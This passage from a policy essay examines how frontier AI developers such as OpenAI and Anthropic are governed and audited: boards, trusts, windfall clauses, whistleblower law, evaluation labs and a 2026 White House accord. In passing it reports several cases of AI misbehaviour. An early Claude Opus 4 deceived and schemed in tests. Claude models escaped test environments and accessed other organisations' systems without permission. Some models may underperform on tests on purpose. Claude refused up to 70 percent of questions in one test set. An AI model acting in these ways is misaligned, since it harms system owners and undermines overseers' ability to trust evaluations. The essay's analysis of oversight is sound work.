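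The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the company and can appoint and remove every director. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not profit. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the commercial board. The Foundation also had a year to add another director who serves only the nonprofit. OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major governance changes.

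On paper, this is the strongest power anyone within a frontier developer's structure has to stop a release. But it is held mostly by the people it is supposed to restrain. Only two of the Foundation's eleven directors do not also sit on the commercial board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site that grades OpenAI on its compliance. The second of them, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine would have to vote, as directors responsible for the mission, against decisions they may have approved as directors of the business.

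Altman or a delegate still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in to stop a release. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, says outsiders can hardly judge how well this works because OpenAI has to publish so little. In a paper abstract on LexBlog, Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA argues that the structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers".

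A stock-market listing could put the agreement under strain. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for one in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Fried told Gioino that if investors balked at the structure, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify it. But Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that a special share lets the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sells its entire 26 percent stake. That protects the mission from dilution, though selling the whole stake would leave the Foundation directing a company in which it had no money.

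### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose some of its directors. The Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. It at first chose one of five directors, and its share grew as Anthropic raised money. It now has the right to choose four of seven.

The Trust's power comes from a single share, one of five classes that Anthropic had when it joined the stock market in November 2026.

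| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
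| N | Amazon, Google, Anthropic's own charitable fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade or replace their directors, and the board would then have to overrule management in time. Before the listing, the charter entitled the trustees to five days' notice of certain major transactions. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

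The Trust has not always had its majority of directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) pointed out that one of the Trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors on each side in early October, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, breaking ties. Outsiders also can't easily tell which directors the Trust chose. Fried and Reiter count Daniela Amodei, the company's president, among them, while loops infers that ordinary shareholders elected her. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement that might settle such questions.

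The trustees' expertise matters too, because a body that can't judge a safety argument will probably defer to the people who make it. In October the trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Trust a good-governance body and not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, an original trustee and the best-known alignment researcher to have served on the Trust, now helps oversee Anthropic's main rival.

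#### The kill switch

Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the Trust without its consent. Anthropic's advisers described this power as a failsafe and said the required majority would rise over time, but the company never disclosed the figure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the Trust might therefore be unable to do anything stockholders disliked.

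Fried and Reiter regard this "kill switch" as a strength. They argue that guardians who know investors can dismiss them will avoid extreme decisions, and that investors are unlikely to dismiss them when humanity really is in danger. But the danger would probably not be obvious. Anthropic's staff could barely agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold, and investors with billions at stake would have a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous evidence as reassuring.

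The founders' new share seems to have changed who can overrule the Trust. If the vote works like a general stockholder vote, no majority can form against the founders' 50.1 percent. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees agree. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that employee shares would act as tie-breakers on some issues. Public investors, who bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion according to Anthropic (2026), have very little power. Their votes matter mainly if the founders can't agree among themselves, because the founders' share then follows the split among Class A holders.

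This arrangement lasts until the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports, so a hostile investor could not replace all the elected directors in a single year. The Trust's share does not expire.

The listing left Anthropic better protected from its investors, but not from its founders. The founders have unusual freedom to be cautious. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that their letter to investors keeps the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if that puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. The company postponed its next training run ten days after the offering closed. But executives, not outside shareholders, proposed dropping the pause commitment in February 2026, and the Trust's existence did not prevent this.

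The founders also have money at stake. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly 20 billion dollars at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that stake, which would leave about 4 billion dollars. A delay that cut the share price by 5 percent would then cost a founder 200 million dollars instead of 1 billion.

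Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two companies do society much good, because rivals without guardians will take whatever business those companies give up. Gan's model gives a little more reason for hope, since one developer's restraint still made catastrophe less likely.

### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years.

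If rivals believed the promise, losing would be less bad for them and they would have less reason to cut corners. In the two-team example from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 would let the leader raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.5.

But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, how close it is to success, and what counts as assistance. No rival can demand help, and OpenAI can edit the charter. A rival could therefore look like the one the charter describes while OpenAI kept competing as before. By October 2026, for example, Anthropic had the best grades in the AI Safety Index and a higher model score than OpenAI from Artificial Analysis. Neither measure gives the odds of success within two years, so they don't prove that the charter's condition holds.

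The clause came closest to being tested during the 2023 crisis. Reuters and *The Information* reported that OpenAI's directors approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and that he declined both. The directors did not publicly invoke the clause, but Amodei's refusal shows that a merger needs a willing partner, even if one developer is ready to stop competing. Competition authorities might also have objected, since their job is to prevent agreements between leading rivals to stop competing.

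### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause is a developer's promise to donate part of any extreme profits. Signing one has a low expected cost, because the developer will probably never earn that much. The clause weakens the motive to race, because the winner would keep less of its profits and the loser would benefit from what the winner gives away.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed the clause in 2020, illustrated it with a donation schedule that works like income tax. A company would donate nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the slice between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the slice between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. A company with profits equal to 2 percent of world output would donate 0.209 percent of world output, or about a tenth of its profits.

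That would hardly slow a race. In the two-team example based on Bova and colleagues' work, giving away a tenth of the prize raises the leader's safety level only from 0.2 to 0.22, while giving away half raises it to 0.36. Even profits of 20 percent of world output would trigger a donation of only about a third, for a safety level of 0.28. A clause meant to change behaviour would need much higher rates than one meant to spread the benefits.

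The promise would be a contract, so the charity or fellow signatories it names could sue to enforce it. But the signatories could agree to cancel it, and a company with a fifth of the world's income might ignore a court order.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019, investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. The limit for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment, so 10 million dollars could return at most 1 billion. In 2025, before OpenAI had made any extreme profits, a restructuring replaced the limits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit now gains from moderate success as well as extreme success, which may be worth more to it, but investors keep most of any windfall.

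### Employees as enforcers

Employees often know that a company has broken a promise long before any outsider does. Suppose 50 people know about a breach and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent. If fear of losing money or work cuts each person's chance to 0.5 percent, the chance of any report falls to 22 percent. A contract that silences staff therefore lowers p in the condition G < p × L about as much as dismissing most of the inspectors would.

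OpenAI had such contracts. Its exit papers asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and threatened to take back their vested shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *Vox*. Within about a week OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. This is the clearest case in which reporting worked, though it worked through the press, after internal complaints had failed to remove the terms.

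The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts. Developers adopted some of these ideas. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement terms would not stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

Reports to a board have a poorer record. Ilya Sutskever testified in 2025 that, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct before they dismissed Altman. The directors acted on the memo, but the dismissal lasted only days. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, sent directors a memo criticising the company's security and lost his job in 2024. He believes the memo contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denies this. None of these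 cases shows an employee's report stopping an unsafe release.

Since January 2026, California law has forbidden frontier developers to retaliate against staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI safety law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, update the person who made the report every month, and brief directors and officers every quarter. An employee who wins in court can recover legal fees.

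The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who finds a problem may not be covered. But because the law also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, safety staff can report a broken promise as a breach of the law, as long as the company hasn't deleted the promise. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025 would cover employees and contractors more broadly, let them complain to the Labor Department, and stop companies from making them waive their rights.

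Employees also have reasons to stay quiet. Fried and Reiter cite the argument that employees paid in shares care more about profit than about the company's mission. OpenAI's employees acted together in 2023 to restore its chief executive, and Anthropic's employees may now hold the deciding votes over its Trust.

### Who can refuse a rewrite?

One objection to all these internal rules is that determined owners can rewrite them. The most complete example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own members and protected the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board decided, over Unilever's objections, to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee a permanent right to keep selling.

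In 2025, a new parent company wrote a nine-year term limit into the bylaws and applied it to directors already serving, which removed the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct, leaving only the owner's appointees. Former directors are challenging the changes in court. Fried and Reiter use the case to warn that guardians may do too much and defeat their own purpose (Fried was an expert witness in a related arbitration). The case seems at least as good a warning against relying on bylaws that the owner can amend.

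The best safeguard is to give an outside party a veto. OpenAI's earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. Because the company needed the attorneys general not to object to its restructuring, the nonprofit kept its power over the board and gained an explicit power to halt releases. OpenAI's directors and investors could not have voted to remove the need for the attorneys general's non-objection.

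The veto is limited because the same officials accepted the end of the profit caps, and they or their successors could accept further changes. They also supervise the corporate structure far more closely than the safety policy. In April 2025, six months before the settlement, OpenAI didn't need anyone's consent to give itself permission to relax safeguards in response to a rival's release. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has comparable leverage over it. Either company could sign a contract giving an outside body the right to block changes to its safety framework, but neither has announced one.

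## Can outside auditors and evaluation labs hold developers to their word?

Outsiders who can't stop a developer from rewriting a promise may still be able to tell whether it is keeping the current one. That raises p, the chance that a breach becomes known. Evaluation labs such as METR test models or safety practices, and external auditors check whether a developer did what it said and report the result. One organisation can do both. But different kinds of audit need very different access, and a developer can pass one audit while breaking a promise that only another would have exposed.

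### What an outsider can check

Testers give a model tasks and record what it does, for example whether it can break into a practice network or whether it deceives its user. They can do some of this with black-box access, which lets them send requests and read replies as ordinary customers do. Testing for the most dangerous abilities requires more access. If a model declines to explain how to grow a virus, testers can't tell whether it is unable to or its safeguards are working, so they need a version without safeguards. Reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, also helps because a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test.

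In a review of a risk argument, the developer argues in a document that a model is safe enough to use, and the reviewer decides whether the evidence supports that conclusion. METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 this way, using the company's own figures to calculate how much AI progress had sped up. A reviewer needs the unredacted report, the data behind it, and developer staff who will answer awkward questions.

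Auditing compliance is mostly a matter of checking records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes such a review as an independent outsider's assessment of whether a company follows a policy, standard or law, and notes that it is often unclear whether developers follow their own frameworks. Suppose a framework requires biology tests and a safety officer's approval before each release. The auditor needs the release log, test dates, approval records and interviews with staff, but doesn't need to work out how dangerous the model is.

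The auditor also has to be the one who chooses which decisions to examine. Suppose a developer made 200 decisions covered by its framework in a year and broke the rules in five. An auditor who picks 20 decisions at random has a 41 percent chance of including at least one breach. If the developer picks the 20, the chance may be zero.

| Job | Question | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
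| Testing a model | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | The model, ideally without safeguards and with its chain of thought | Models the company doesn't submit, and the company's own conduct |
| Reviewing a risk argument | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | Unredacted reports, underlying data, staff | Facts the company leaves out |
| Auditing compliance | Did the company do what its policy requires? | Logs, governance records, interviews, a free choice of sample | Weak rules, and promises the company has already deleted |

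Most outside scrutiny so far has consisted of testing models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access that the public had. They focused on what models can do and, increasingly, on how models tend to behave, and paid little attention to how companies manage risk. Their evaluations were also snapshots, because companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators test them again.

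An audit that checks a developer at a single point in time can't ensure that it keeps its commitments, because it could breach them the day after the auditor leaves. With annual audits, a breach that starts on a random day will last six months on average before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They also want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

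They also propose four assurance levels, based on how much an audit takes on trust. At the first level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information and an examination of the whole company. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet perform audits at the top two levels.

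Current audits are much better at catching carelessness than bad faith, and a company that deliberately breaks a burdensome promise has a strong reason to mislead its auditor. Deeper access seems to help. In 2026, METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents after studying the system from inside, and OpenAI extended the monitoring.

### Who the evaluation labs are and who pays them

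METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It relies mainly on donations. In 2025 it said it had accepted free model access and computing credits from developers, but no payment for its evaluations. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023 with philanthropic grants, tests whether models scheme, meaning they pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Transluce, another non-profit, builds open tools for examining how models behave. Irregular, a venture-backed company, tests models' hacking abilities and has leading developers as customers.

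Other organisations are closer to traditional auditing. AVERI, a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, promotes standards for auditing frontier developers. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited reviews of AI systems. (Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so many of the people calling for more audits work for organisations that could carry them out. They are also the people who know most about the subject.)

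An evaluation lab that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer for access to its models. If the lab publishes a damaging report, it may not get early access to the next model, and without that access it has much less to offer its donors. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Evaluators usually work under confidential, one-off contracts, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Developers' reports sometimes mention outside testers without naming them.

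Outside evaluators may have to give a developer some control over what they publish in exchange for deep access. OpenAI shared sensitive information with METR for its August 2025 report on GPT-5, and in return OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said it did not apply to the other reports on its website. The condition doesn't show that OpenAI removed anything, but readers had no way to check.

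Developers do sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived and schemed too often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice, but it could have chosen not to.

### The White House Accord

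In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, the United States government asked developers to make outside scrutiny routine. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump signed the accord with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, before the accord, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their intended environments.

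The text, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces almost in full, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
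2. An internal team. It checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. It independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. An independent committee of the board. It receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

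The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices. The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties.

In September the Accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it now owns.

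| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to review how well it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

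The deadlines are in an odd order. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may sign a contract without knowing which standards it will apply. The audit has no deadline, so the board committee may meet before the auditor has reported anything. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have 31 days to learn how a frontier developer works and tell the board whether the developer's controls are adequate.

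The last commitment is the weakest, since the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the Accord's dates make it easier to judge. Companies have a fairly good record of keeping promises that have a deadline and a visible result, and by the new year it should be clear whether all six have named an auditor.

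### What supporters and critics make of it

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions open. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

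The supporters' view has some merit. Nobody yet knows which controls work best, and a detailed law could lock in the wrong ones. The Accord also makes particular people responsible. If a board committee has received a written warning, its members can't easily claim later that they didn't know.

The critics object first to its scope. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as the company intended. A developer whose weak controls work as intended could therefore get a better report than one whose ambitious controls sometimes fail. None of the four layers requires a company to pause or to keep its frontier safety framework unchanged. In Gan's model,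 safety audits of this kind do not slow the race.

Enforcement is weaker still. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish it. If the committee ignores a serious finding, the public may never hear of it. The Accord may therefore leave directors much better informed about breaches but barely raise the chance that outsiders learn of them.

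The Accord also doesn't establish who counts as an auditor. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, complains in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that it doesn't define the qualifications an assessor needs, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a lab with full access to its records, while the other might hire a consultancy that helped design the controls under review. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter accreditation rules, but she is right that the Accord leaves these terms undefined.

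Concern for reputation may not be enough to keep auditors rigorous, even if customers learn to distrust weak audits. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's most respected accounting firms when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about 52 million dollars, more than half for services other than the audit. The risk of ruin did not make Andersen careful enough to avoid the scandal that destroyed it.

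### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on what happens when clients choose and pay their auditors comes from a study of factories in western India, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

The state of Gujarat required a yearly environmental audit of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. In a two-year experiment with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the existing one.

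Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

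The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant's reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the false reports were due more to the incentives than to the individual auditors.

Plants responded to the more truthful reports by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the middle of the distribution to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

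#### How far does it carry over to AI?

The trial is strong evidence about auditors' incentives because it randomised a large number of plants, measured the true figures separately, and found a large gap (7 versus 59 percent). Under the Accord, each developer can choose, pay and replace its auditor, as the plants could under the old system.

The trial can't show which part of the new system produced the results, because plants got randomly assigned auditors, pooled fees and repeat measurements together. A reformer who copied only the cheapest part might see much less improvement.

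Measurement is a bigger obstacle. A technician can put a probe into a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI audits can come closer to this than others. A second lab can rerun a test on a stored copy of the same model, although small changes to the prompts or tools can change the score. It can also check whether a required test took place before a release. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a risk argument is convincing, as METR's and Anthropic's staff did about the threshold for automated research. Docking one expert's pay for failing to match the other would therefore be unfair.

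The plants also faced a regulator that could shut them down, and truthful reports reduced pollution partly because a bad report could lead to punishment. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, the same researchers found that roughly doubling government inspections barely improved compliance, largely because the extra visits rarely uncovered the extreme violations that the regulator was inclined to punish. The Accord has no penalties. Better auditors would probably make reports on AI developers more truthful, but it is much less certain that developers would then behave better.

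Evaluators at METR and Apollo may also resist pressure better than Gujarat's auditors did, because people often join those labs out of worry about AI. Gujarat's auditors sold a routine service that many clients wanted as cheaply as possible. But the Accord creates six well-paid contracts that any firm can compete for, and a developer looking for an easy audit has no reason to hire the most worried people in the field.

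The trial seems a good guide to how commercial AI auditors will behave if nothing changes, but a weaker guide to how much reform would improve safety.

### Making auditors less dependent on their clients

An auditor faces a temptation similar to the developer's. Suppose an honest but damaging report brings a 50 percent chance of losing a contract worth 10 million dollars in future profits, an expected cost of 5 million. A falsely favourable report has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor 40 million in lost business, an expected cost of 2 million. An auditor that cared only about money would write the false report unless somebody reduced the expected cost of the honest one or raised that of the false one enough to reverse the comparison.

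#### Pooled fees

Developers could pay into a common fund, from which an independent administrator would pay the auditors. A developer could then no longer punish an auditor by withholding its fee. But this achieves little on its own if developers still choose their auditors, because a developer can switch to a more lenient one the next year.

A voluntary fund is also vulnerable to losing a large member. If six developers each paid in 10 million dollars a year, the fund would lose a sixth of its income if one left in protest. If contributions rose with revenue, the largest developer might contribute half. Members could guard against this by committing to several years of payments that they owe even if they leave. Philanthropic funding would avoid the problem, but it could hardly pay for permanent audits of some of the world's richest companies, and donors' own views could influence the work.

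#### Random assignment

If someone other than the developer picks the auditor, an honest report no longer puts the auditor's contract at risk. In the example, the auditor no longer loses 5 million dollars by being honest, so even a 5 percent chance of exposure makes lying unprofitable. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its environmental audits in 2015, which shows that an ordinary public agency can run such a scheme.

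Random assignment would be harder with a handful of developers and few qualified auditors. If only three labs could judge evidence about biological weapons, each developer would get each lab about a third of the time and would soon learn the labs' habits. If two of the three had also advised the developer on its safeguards, conflict-of-interest rules would leave only one candidate. The administrator could draw auditors separately for each speciality and combine them into a team. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise.

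Random assignment doesn't stop an auditor from hoping for a job at a developer. In a small field where developers pay far more than non-profits, this may be a more serious conflict of interest than the fee. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. But these periods would keep out recent employees of developers, who are often the ones who know where to look for problems.

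#### Accreditation and repeat checks

Accreditation means that a recognised body certifies who may audit and can withdraw the certificate. Brundage and colleagues propose different tiers and specialities of accreditation, so that an expert in network security would not automatically qualify to judge a model's alignment. They would also place an "auditor of auditors" above the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The new body would be a non-profit, but the government would have final approval of its standards.

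This body could also repeat a sample of each auditor's work, as the technicians did in Gujarat. If repeat checks raised the chance of exposing a false report from 5 to 20 percent, the expected cost of lying in the example would rise from 2 million to 8 million dollars. That exceeds the 5 million dollar cost of honesty, so repeat checks could work even if developers still chose their auditors. They seem the most useful first reform, because a developer that resists letting others choose its auditor might still accept them.

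Much depends on who writes the entry requirements. Accountants might favour long experience of checking procedures, which most evaluation labs lack, while the labs might favour technical knowledge that few accountants have. Desai accepts that the work requires both. The American accountants' institute has begun to combine the two by working with AIUC, a company that insures and certifies AI systems, on a product that pairs a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The product is for businesses that sell agents, and doesn't test whether a frontier developer kept a promise to delay a model.

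Strict requirements could also leave too few auditors. The companies have to hire auditors by 31 December, when no accreditation scheme for frontier audits will exist yet. Certifying auditors provisionally, and requiring them to disclose all their other work for the client, would be better than waiting for a scheme or accepting any auditor.

#### Duties to publish

A developer that controls publication can suppress an honest audit report. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The public would get a summary or redacted version, while the board and in some cases a regulator would get the full text.

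The developer should be able to correct factual errors in an auditor's report and ask for the removal of secrets that would help an attacker, but someone else should decide whether a passage is dangerous. The report should be due on a fixed date, so that the developer can't delay it until after a release. The developer should also have to disclose publicly any change of auditor. Companies listed in the United States must already announce when they replace their financial auditor and disclose any recent disagreements with it. A similar rule for safety auditors would make it riskier for a developer to dismiss an auditor for reporting bad news.

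Developers reasonably worry that auditors who must publish will find less, because staff will tell them less. The audit contract can reduce this risk by protecting individuals' names and confidential methods, but it should also guarantee access for several years. Otherwise a developer can respond to an unwelcome report by shutting the auditor out, even if the auditor is paid by someone independent of the developer.

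Suppose an auditor has a 60 percent chance of finding a breach and a 50 percent chance of reporting it frankly, and a frank report has a 20 percent chance of reaching the public. The chance that the breach becomes known is then 6 percent (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2). If keeping a promise would cost the developer $2 billion, the loss from exposure would have to exceed about $33 billion to make breaking the promise unprofitable. Requiring every report to be published would raise the chance of exposure to 30 percent and lower the necessary loss to $6.7 billion. If randomly assigning auditors and repeating checks also made 90 percent of reports frank, the chance would be 54 percent and the necessary loss $3.7 billion.

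## Can the industry police itself?

Rival developers have the expertise to judge each other's safety work and a reason to do so, since a disaster at one company could lead to strict laws for all of them. An industry body could build on this by writing common rules and inspecting its members, but it could also shield those members from criticism and new competitors.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps companies share information about severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. Each of the six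 companies has an employee on the board.

Information sharing is probably the Frontier Model Forum's most useful work. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about flaws in their models' safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A developer gives up little by sharing these, and each member learns of attacks that might also work on its own models. But the Forum publishes few details, so outsiders can't tell how much the members hold back.

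The Forum has also begun to set common measures. In late 2026 it released a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score how much dangerous capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar scores. If they do, a company will find it harder to pass off a serious failure as a minor one.

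Its $12 million research fund, which philanthropists helped pay for, gave $4 million to 12 recipients in the first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in the second. One grant produced a 322-question test of whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research.

None of this involves binding rules, inspections or penalties. The Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, too little to pay for many inspectors. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were all already members when they weakened their promises to pause, and the Forum had no power to stop them.

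### Two cases of rivals acting together

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models avoided many false answers by refusing to answer, and that they refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one set.

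Both companies published their results, so competitors can evidently criticise each other's products in public without breaking off contact. But the companies had already released the models, so the tests came too late to influence that decision. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models because they feared competition regulators. They may also have wanted to protect their secrets. The exercise tested how the models behaved and didn't check whether either company was keeping its promises.

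The two companies acted together again on 5 December 2026, after finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They had already told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

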